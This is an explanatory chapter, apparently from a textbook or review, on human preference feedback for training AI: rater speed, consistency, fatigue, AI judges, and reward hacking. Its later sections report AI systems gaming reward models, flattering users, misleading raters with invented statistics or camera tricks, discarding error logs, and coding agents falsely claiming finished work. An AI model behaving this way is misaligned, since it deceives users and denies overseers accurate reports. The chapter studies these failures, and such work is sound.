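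If training needs a single reward, someone has to decide how much each criterion counts. Suppose one response is ahead by 1.0 on helpfulness and behind by 0.5 on truthfulness. With equal weights, it leads by 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. If truthfulness counts three times as much as helpfulness, it trails by 0.5 and its chance falls to 38%. The rater's answers on the separate criteria don't determine which weighting is right. An overall verdict on the same pair can help because it shows which response the rater preferred when the criteria conflicted, so there is good reason to keep the overall question when adding more specific ones.

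## How fast raters work, how often they err and how they tire

Even when the question is well worded, raters have to answer it hundreds or thousands of times. Some hurry, some get bored, and some have no settled opinion. How much this harms the feedback depends partly on how long each answer takes, because a fast rater can make more mistakes than a slow one and still provide as much information per hour.

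### Time per comparison

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the labeling time for their Atari experiments using a rate of 750 comparisons per hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, the 6,800 comparisons in their largest training schedule would take about nine hours.

Reading usually takes much longer. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology each judged 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. They took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, including the time to answer six questions. Reading alone would take nearly four minutes at an ordinary 240 words a minute, because each story was about 450 words long.

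The table adds timings from the *FARPLS* trial, in which people compared videos of a robot arm moving a can, and from the earlier experiments on speech and on highlighting.

| What raters compared | Time per pair | Pairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Atari clips of 1.7 seconds | 4.8 s | 750 |
| Videos of a robot arm, up to 8 seconds | 11.7 s | 307 |
| The same videos with charts and key moments | 16.3 s | 221 |
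| Two responses read as text | 79 s | 46 |
| Two short stories, with six questions | 312 s | 12 |
| Two long answers to difficult questions | 419 s | 9 |

Length explains much of this difference. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. They took about 20 seconds per tweet at first and under 9 seconds later on. Labelling one tweet is easier than comparing two texts, but the study shows that short text can be almost as quick to judge as video.

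### Mistakes and changed answers

Human raters in the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons. The usual allowance for random answers amounts to an error rate of 5%, the low end of that range. To test how much such mistakes matter, the researchers had a program answer instead, at different error rates. Errors at the human level did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game and most pairs of clips contain none, so a few wrong answers can outweigh the few informative ones.

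Most projects have no game score to check raters' answers against. Developers can instead show each rater some pairs twice and measure consistency, or how often the rater gives the same answer both times.

The FARPLS trial had 42 people compare pairs of videos. Half used an ordinary display that showed the two videos side by side. The other half used a display with buttons that jumped to key moments, such as a collision or the release of a can, and charts that showed when a feature of a video was unusual. This display also arranged the pairs in a more varied order and gave raters feedback on their consistency. Everyone judged 105 different pairs, plus ten repeats spread through the session.

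Average consistency was 0.79 with the ordinary display and 0.89 with the enhanced one. Total time rose 39%, from 1,350 to 1,877 seconds. The trial tested all the additions together, so it can't show which of them helped. The feedback may have raised consistency without improving judgment. Because a message about carefulness followed each repeated pair, raters might have realised that the system was checking their answers and tried harder to remember their earlier ones.

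Raters felt about equally confident with both displays (4.81 and 5.29 out of 7, not a significant difference). Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to their consistency, so developers can't rely on raters to report when their answers are unstable.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar test for text. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about them. Ten people judged 75 of these pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" choices, though the second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 29 choices. Some of the changes may have been to a tie, since raters could also call the answers about the same.

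The robot raters saw repeated pairs within one session, when they might still remember them, while the text raters had three days to forget their answers or change their minds. These figures therefore don't show that people are less consistent about text than about robots.

### How much information an hour of rating provides

Consistency can be turned into an estimated error rate. Suppose that each pair has one correct answer and that a rater gets it wrong with probability $e$, independently each time. Two answers to the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong, so the consistency $c$ is

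$$c = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

For a rater who is right more often than wrong, this gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

An answer with error rate $e$ then carries $1 - H(e)$ bits of information, where $H$ is the binary entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains after the answer:

$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

A rater's answer to a choice between two options carries 1 bit of information if the rater is always right and none if the rater guesses at random. At an error rate of 10%, an answer carries only 0.53 bits, because nobody knows which answers are wrong.

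For the two FARPLS displays, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Ordinary display | Enhanced display |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Estimated error rate | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Information per answer | 0.47 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Answers per hour | 307 | 221 |
| Information per hour | 145 bits | 150 bits |

The enhanced display halves the estimated error rate, but the extra time it takes cancels almost all of the benefit. The remaining difference of 5 bits an hour is far too small to be meaningful. If the true consistency with the ordinary display were 0.82, well within the uncertainty of such a small trial, that display would provide about 163 bits an hour, more than the enhanced one.

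Either display therefore works if a simulator can produce as many clips as needed and only the raters' time costs money. If each video requires a real robot and someone to reset the scene, the enhanced display is better because it yields 44% more information per pair.

The same formula gives about 400 to 535 bits an hour for the Atari raters, which fits Ibarz and colleagues' estimate of "a few hundred bits per hour". Even without mistakes, the story readers could provide at most 12 bits an hour about which story was better overall. Their five other answers added information, but probably much less than five times as much, since a reader who finds a story more engaging will often find it more authentic too. But bits measure only how well an answer settles the question, and learning which of two whole stories is better may be more useful to a developer than learning which of two 1.7-second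 clips is.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and raters guess at random on the other half. Their answers are then consistent 75% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of about 15%, although the true rate is 25%. The calculation also leaves out ties, which the FARPLS raters could choose, and the possibility that raters remember their first answer, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

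A consistent rater can also be wrong. The formula for $c$ gives the same result for an error rate of 10% as for one of 90%, so someone who has misunderstood the instructions and nearly always picks the worse clip looks as reliable as a good rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so repeated pairs won't reveal the difference, and developers have to ask raters how they understand the question.

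Errors may also lean in one direction, and then collecting more answers won't average them out. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better reward model.

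Rating errors can also be hard to detect after training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed some of the choices in a public collection of about 160,000 text comparisons and trained two reward models on the result. With 10% of the choices reversed, the smaller model picked the preferred response only 0.9 percentage points less often than before, a drop that few developers would notice. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank steadily as Wu reversed more choices, and halved when about 16% were reversed, compared with about 33% for the larger model. Errors in close pairs did far more damage than the same number of errors in clear ones. If the three-day test is typical, these more damaging errors are also more common, since people in that test changed their answers more often when their preference was slight.

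### Boredom, declining care and unstable opinions

Raters who give unreliable answers may be bored, careless or undecided. These problems can look alike in the data, but they need different remedies.

Boredom is the easiest to observe, because raters complain about it. Three of the 12 people interviewed for FARPLS said they felt bored and mentally exhausted, although the interviewees had spent only about 15 minutes on average making comparisons. One called the work "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left. In the later trial, raters worked longer with the enhanced display than with the ordinary one but reported less boredom (4.19 out of 7, compared with 4.95), so boredom depends on more than the time spent.

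Bored raters don't necessarily give worse answers. The FARPLS raters became faster during the session. The researchers attribute this to practice and don't report whether consistency fell towards the end. Reading may be less monotonous, because every text is different. The seven story readers kept a steady pace through about five hours of work, spread over up to a week, and four of them reported no fatigue. Only one said that fatigue would have changed their answers, though two others said "maybe". The seven readers agreed with each other on 53.8% of judgments, barely more than chance. Differences in taste probably explain this better than tiredness, since the readers' pace was steady and the stories were closely matched.

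Abdulmumin and colleagues found stronger signs that raters grew less careful. Their three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets over about two months. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. The researchers call this autopilot, meaning that the rater presses the same button without really considering each tweet.

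Longer runs of the same label can also come from the tweets themselves. Given how common each label was in the finished collection, tweets in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets even with careful labelling. The average in the last batches was only moderately higher, and a batch with unusually many neutral tweets could account for some of the rise.

Speed was a poor warning sign. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. A rule that flags fast raters would have flagged them at the wrong time. It would also have flagged the fastest story reader, a professional reader who took a median of 108 seconds per pair and didn't distort the overall results.

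Raters can also be inconsistent while paying full attention, because they have no firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Such an exchange gives a rater little to have an opinion about. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that repeated the user's message. This looks more like inattention, because anyone who read the reply properly would see that it had failed.

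Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which one person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, and four to confusion or careless reading. But they inferred these causes from the content of each exchange, so they could have mistaken inattention for a lack of preference when, for example, a rater gave the same greeting three different scores.

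Wu tested how firmly people hold on to a choice they have just made. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After half of these comparisons, a new page showed one response under a heading that called it their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. People did not object in 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. This failure is called choice blindness. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

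The 91% figure does not mean that those preferences are meaningless. The swap came after the choice, on a page with nothing to compare, so the original choice could still have been careful. Some raters may have noticed the swap and said nothing. In some cases, raters justified the response on the page with reasons that fitted the one they had chosen. The result is more troubling for developers who ask raters to explain their choices, because people can write a convincing explanation for a choice they never made. Wu tested only text, and a swapped robot clip might be easier to spot if the two robots move very differently.

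Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress could also shift people's choices. For example, raters who spend weeks reading about violence might all become harsher or all become more tolerant, and averaging their answers would not remove the shift. This is plausible but untested. Such a shift would matter more for text than for robot clips, which rarely show anything upsetting.

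### Keeping answers reliable

Repeating some pairs adds little work and can reveal all of these problems, though it doesn't distinguish one from another. In the FARPLS trial, repeats took up ten of the 115 comparisons. Ten repeats per person are enough to compare two large groups but too few to judge an individual. A rater whose true consistency is 0.79 will match on six or fewer of ten repeats about one time in seven. Swapping the left and right positions on the second showing keeps someone who always clicks on the left from looking perfectly consistent.

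Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend tracking runs of identical answers and calling a break or a discussion when a run gets too long. This should work even better for comparisons than for tweets, because if software places the better option on the left or right at random, runs of "left" or "right" should average two answers, whatever the clips or responses contain. A much higher average would be good evidence that a rater has stopped looking at them.

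They also recommend having all raters finish a batch within about 48 hours. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. But the long gaps occurred mostly in the later batches, when the students were also busy with tests and deadlines, so the gaps may not have caused the lower agreement. Near-perfect agreement within a minute might also mean the students were sitting together and talking.

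The FARPLS system suggested a break whenever a rater contradicted an earlier answer. An average user of the ordinary display would trigger that message on about one in five repeated pairs, so it works better as a reminder to rest than as a way to identify tired raters. Raters found the feedback moderately helpful against boredom (5.05 out of 7), but the trial did not test breaks alone.

The same system first showed raters pairs of very different videos, so that they could see the range of what the robot did, and later mixed easy pairs with hard ones. Raters gave this order 6.24 out of 7 for helping them settle on criteria. Several also said they would find the work more rewarding if they could see the robot improve, which online feedback makes possible.

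Comparing several responses at once, as Ziegler and colleagues' raters did, also yields more information per hour. Suppose the prompt takes 60 seconds to read and each response takes 20. A choice between two takes 100 seconds and provides at most 1 bit, or 36 bits an hour. Picking the best of four takes 140 seconds and provides up to 2 bits, or 51 an hour. Ranking all four would provide up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, but sorting them takes extra time. A ranking also orders six pairs, but these are not six independent judgments, because if the rater misreads one response, three of the six may be wrong.

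Robot clips have no shared prompt to read, so most of this saving disappears. Picking the best of four clips still provides twice as much information as choosing between two, but if watching them also takes twice as long, the rater gives no more information per minute. Showing all four at once would save time, but the rater could easily miss a small fault in one of them.

Coarser labels can help when raters have only a vague preference. On a scale from 0 to 100, people make distinctions they can't reproduce. One rater gave the same answer about a political question scores of 63 and 85. Asking which option is better, with a tie allowed, avoids much of this problem. Developers can also keep only the strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when it tested models, but that left just 291 of 821 judgments. Giving slight preferences less weight in training would waste less of the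 raters' work.

### Replacing people with AI raters

An AI model can judge pairs all day without the boredom a person would feel, and it costs far less. But its consistency is even weaker evidence of accuracy than a person's, because it can make the same mistake every time.

The story experiment shows how large the difference can be. Alongside the seven readers, a set of AI judges scored each story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. In every pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which works through a task before it answers, and the other from a model that doesn't. The AI judges gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 59 of 60 pairs, but the readers preferred those stories in only 55.2% of their votes. For one family of models, the readers chose the reasoning model's story just 42.9% of the time, while the AI judges favoured it in 19 of 20 pairs.

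The AI judge had seemed suitable beforehand because its scores correlated at 0.646 with people's ratings of an older set of stories, which differed more in quality. All five versions of the judge favoured the reasoning models, so comparing the versions did not reveal a problem. The judge gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, which suggests that it was partly responding to style. Most of the versions used Llama models from 2024, and newer models may judge stories better.

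AI raters also had trouble predicting which personalised answers people would like. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge that could see the user's personal details agreed with that user's clear preferences 59.6% of the time. People don't always agree with themselves, but if their 73.9% consistency reflects independent errors, a judge that knew their true preferences would still match their answers about 85% of the time. The AI judge favoured the personalised answers much more often than the users did.

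AI raters' opinions can be unstable too. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but some did so only because their written reasons were still in the conversation. When the models gave their first choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu pressed the models to reconsider a choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. AI raters should therefore judge each pair in a fresh conversation, with no hint of which answer the developer wants.

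An AI rater may not see all of a robot's motion, because video takes a lot of computing power to process and a developer may send the model only a few still frames. The first, middle and last frames of a 1.5-second clip are 0.75 seconds apart, and a robot could stumble and recover between them. The FARPLS videos ran for up to 8 seconds at 20 frames per second, or 160 frames. If the can hit the table in two of those frames, three frames picked at random would have about a 4% chance of including the collision. A person watching the video may also overlook the collision, but the video does show it. Software that detects collisions could pick out the right frames for the AI rater, as the FARPLS display did for people.

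Reversing the order of the two options is a better check on an AI rater than repeating pairs, because it exposes a bias towards whichever option comes first. Repeated pairs reveal little, since many models can be set to give the same answer every time. Developers still need people to judge a sample of the same pairs, to find out whether the model's choices match theirs. The sample should come from the policy's current behaviour, since the story judge did well on old stories and badly on new ones.

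## Detecting and preventing reward hacking on robot motion and on text

A policy can misbehave even when its raters are careful and consistent, because training reinforces whatever scores highest, which can include behaviour nobody had in mind when the raters gave their answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when behaviour earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure.

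A robot learning to pick up a cup of coffee might twitch beside the cup because an error in the reward model gives that motion a high score, although any rater would reject it. It might hold its gripper in front of the cup, which misleads raters watching the video into thinking it has a grip. Or it might snatch the cup and spill some coffee, which raters sincerely but wrongly reward because they are judging speed. New ratings from the same raters would stop the twitching, but not the fake grip or the spill.

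### Loopholes in the reward model

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy for Pong, a simple table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It repeated the same sequence of moves in endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, so the failure did not come from a rater being fooled or misunderstanding the game.

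A reward model that has learned alongside a policy through a whole successful training run may still be unsafe to reuse. Ibarz and colleagues froze such models and trained new policies on their scores in nine Atari games. No frozen model worked significantly better than one that kept learning alongside the policy. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the frozen models worked much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. Raters' mistakes probably can't explain this, because each frozen model came from the best of several runs, and only the experiments in which a program answered instead of human raters had several runs.

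They trace some of the loopholes to badly timed rewards. Suppose a game gives 100 points for picking up a key, but the reward model gives 20 for stepping up to the key and 80 for taking it. Over a minute of ordinary play, the total is correct. But a policy that repeatedly steps up to the key and backs away collects 20 points on each approach, and after six approaches it has earned more than it would by taking the key. A reward model that matches the score over 1,000 steps can therefore still be easy to exploit if it matches poorly over 25.

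The size of a reward is also hard to learn from choices, because a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model did not learn how many more points a player earns for surfacing with a full load of divers than for shooting enemies. The policy never learned to surface, partly for this reason and partly because the penalty for ending the game was too small.

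Online feedback corrected reward hacking in Atari. Once an exploit becomes common in the policy's behaviour, it appears in the clips, raters reject it, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Even with online feedback, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when many of the preference labels were wrong.

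The correction can also be slow. Human raters in that study judged new clips about every six hours, and the policy took about 1.2 million steps between batches. The researchers asked for fewer comparisons as training went on, and their schedule implies about 57 per batch by the end, or 114 clips. A loophole that takes up 1% of the policy's time would appear in about one of those clips. An exploit that is brief but does a lot of damage could therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

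For text, Ziegler and colleagues found fully online data collection hard to manage. By the time they identified a careless rater, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. They recommend working in batches, where the policy trains on a frozen reward model for a while, raters make choices about its new behaviour, and those choices are used to update the reward model before the next batch. This leaves time to check the raters but gives the policy longer to exploit each version of the reward model.

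### Raters who reward the wrong thing

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores a building full of traps. The raters in the study by Ibarz and colleagues marked clips down when the character died, although the game score doesn't penalise deaths. This made the agent passive, since a character that hardly moves rarely dies. Raters also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped policies in repeating the same behaviour without making progress. In Pong and Breakout, where raters valued hitting the ball over scoring, the agent could sometimes gain more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

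The instructions told these raters to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they still rewarded apparent progress, which researchers call shaping. Shaping worked well in the racing game Enduro, where Christiano and colleagues' raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The resulting policy beat a policy trained on the real score, which seldom discovered overtaking by chance. Closing in on the car ahead usually leads to passing it, but a character rewarded for staying alive can do so indefinitely without advancing. Before asking raters to reward a step towards the goal, developers should consider what a policy would do if it pursued only that step.

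The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 are the best-documented early case of reward hacking in text. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters nevertheless preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. A program that only copied the first three sentences beat the trained model 55% of the time on posts and 60% on articles.

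The copying model's summaries were more accurate than those of a model trained to imitate human summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries of posts and 30 of news from each model. For the copying model, 26 of the post summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the other model. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, so the raters were partly following instructions when they preferred copied summaries.

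Accuracy doesn't explain why the copied summaries beat human-written ones so easily, though. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copied sentences, since that is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Collecting feedback online didn't discourage the copying, because raters liked the copies in every new batch, and it made the raters' shortcut harder to notice.

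Length can be a similar shortcut. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a reward model fitted to votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer and worse answers. The paper classes this as exploiting the reward model without misleading people, since readers can easily tell that the answers have got worse.

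### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Flattery is harder to classify because people often like it. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in a set of human preference data from Anthropic were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on these preferences sometimes made a model more agreeable and less truthful.

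A slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link a tilt in the reward to a drift in the model's behaviour, and a formula from the 2019 experiments shows how steep the drift can be. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model $\rho$, the policy that scores best is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

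Suppose the original model flatters the user half the time, and raters choose the flattering response 60% of the time when responses are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that 60% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the best policy is about 58 times as likely to flatter as not, so it flatters 98% of the time. Actual training usually stops short of this optimum but moves toward it. If β were 1, the best policy would flatter 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it.

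On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish a test of each change alone, so it is unknown how much the user ratings contributed.

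Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. It had no test for flattery at the time and started adding one afterwards.

The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. Training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so good results in the trial mostly confirmed that the training had worked. They could not show whether the ratings still reflected good answers.

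### Behaviour that misleads the rater

In the robot example that OpenAI published in 2017, a policy that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed the gripper between the camera and the object, so that the gripper appeared to be holding it on the rater's screen. The policy could learn this without any plan to deceive. Among many random movements, a few happened to look like a grasp. Raters picked those clips, the reward model correctly learned what they approved of, and the policy made the same movements more often.

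Continued feedback did not solve the problem, because each new clip came from the same misleading angle. OpenAI solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge how far away the gripper was.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with text. In one task, a language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, during which they could run the code and write their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers and compared people's verdicts on the model's output before and after it was trained, using 250 questions per task.

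The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model made for this task. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their raters mostly ran a few simple tests.

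| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every version, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The error rate went up for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the version, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

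The trained question-answering model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and argued more consistently than before training. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters relied even more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

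The programming model had learned to exploit an automatic test, and the same trick fooled people because they checked programs in much the same way. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that mistakes in the set-up produced much of this effect. The reward models for the question task were not given the story, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded convincing. The language model's training extracts were so short that 86 to 88% of questions could not be answered from them. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same answer, either A or B, to nearly every question.

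They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the missing information again but kept the newer model, the reward hacking did not return, though accuracy stayed close to chance. So the missing stories explain the failure to learn, but the hacking seems to have also depended on other details of the original set-up.

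*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies also truncate long texts in training, and that real raters can't check a long document for every answer. Their own raters, for example, had three minutes and access to the full story, which was about 5,000 tokens long and would take roughly 15 minutes to read.

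Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, but the question task is now weak evidence that ordinary training causes this. The programming task is stronger evidence, although about a third of its problems were also cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

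*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another model. After the model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of shopping questions, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### When raters see only part of what happened

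Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of what training does when raters have incomplete information. Their rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and considers which trajectories $s$ could have produced it. The rater then judges by the average value of those possibilities:

$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s), \qquad P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\bar G(o_2)-\bar G(o_1)\big)}$$

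Here $G(s)$ is the true total reward of trajectory $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the rater assigns to $s$ after seeing $o$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward the rater believes the trajectory earned in place of the true reward, and ordinary training learns that believed reward as if it were the true one.

In their main example, an agent has to install software called CUDA. It can run the installer normally, so that any error appears in the log, run it with an instruction that discards error messages, or skip the installation. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and discarded the error.

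Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −8, because the user then relies on software that isn't installed. The installer works half the time. A trusting rater who sees nothing about CUDA thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the empty log at 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
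|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and discards errors | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.8 |

Discarding errors is the worst choice, but it looks like the best one to a rater who sees only the logs. When this rater compares the logs of a visible failure and a hidden one, they pick the hidden failure about 98.5% of the time. With full information, they would pick it about 5% of the time. Another million comparisons would only make the 98.5% estimate more precise. Online feedback has the same limit, because each new hidden error produces another clean log.

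A more suspicious rater would help here. With these numbers, showing errors looks better than hiding them once the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

But suspicion causes another problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want, to prove it did the work.

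To define the two failures, Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater overestimates or underestimates a trajectory:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ \bar G(o_s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - \bar G(o_s)\big)$$

where $o_s$ is what the rater sees of $s$. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better to the rater and has a higher average $E^+$. It shows overjustification if it lowers the average $E^-$ but earns less true reward, as with the long log. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best one doesn't look best, the first must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Neither definition requires any intent on the part of the system.

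Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see by modelling their beliefs. In four small simulations, this method found the best policy three times, though once by luck. But a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward that badly overvalues discarding errors can therefore fit those choices perfectly. Developers would also have to know what each rater believes, which is unrealistic outside a toy example.

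Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments of partial records with a few expensive judgments of complete ones. Raters could also question the policy about what it did, but this helps only if the answers are true.

### Language agents that overstate their work

Lang and colleagues mention in passing that an AI system may itself describe the results of its actions to the rater, a further complication that the theory leaves out. Language agents routinely do this in a report at the end of a run, and a busy user may read nothing else.

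In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 work reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success.

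In one session, an agent reported that its changes would ensure certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same missing-table errors. The new code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had edited the files, so a rater who glanced at the changes would have seen plausible work. Sorting out problems like this took users an average of 4.3 further messages and the agent 12.71 minutes of recorded work.

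*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested the same behaviour under controlled conditions by asking 12 models to review collections of files, such as a payment service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the models' memory limits, and the prompts did not encourage cheating. Software counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results.

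In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

A rater comparing only the final reports would probably prefer "I reviewed all the files" to "I didn't get to some of them", so training on such choices would reward the false claim. But neither study trained an agent, so they don't show that human approval caused this behaviour, and some of the false claims may be ordinary mistakes. However, Smyth and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, even when graders favour finished tasks over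 honesty.

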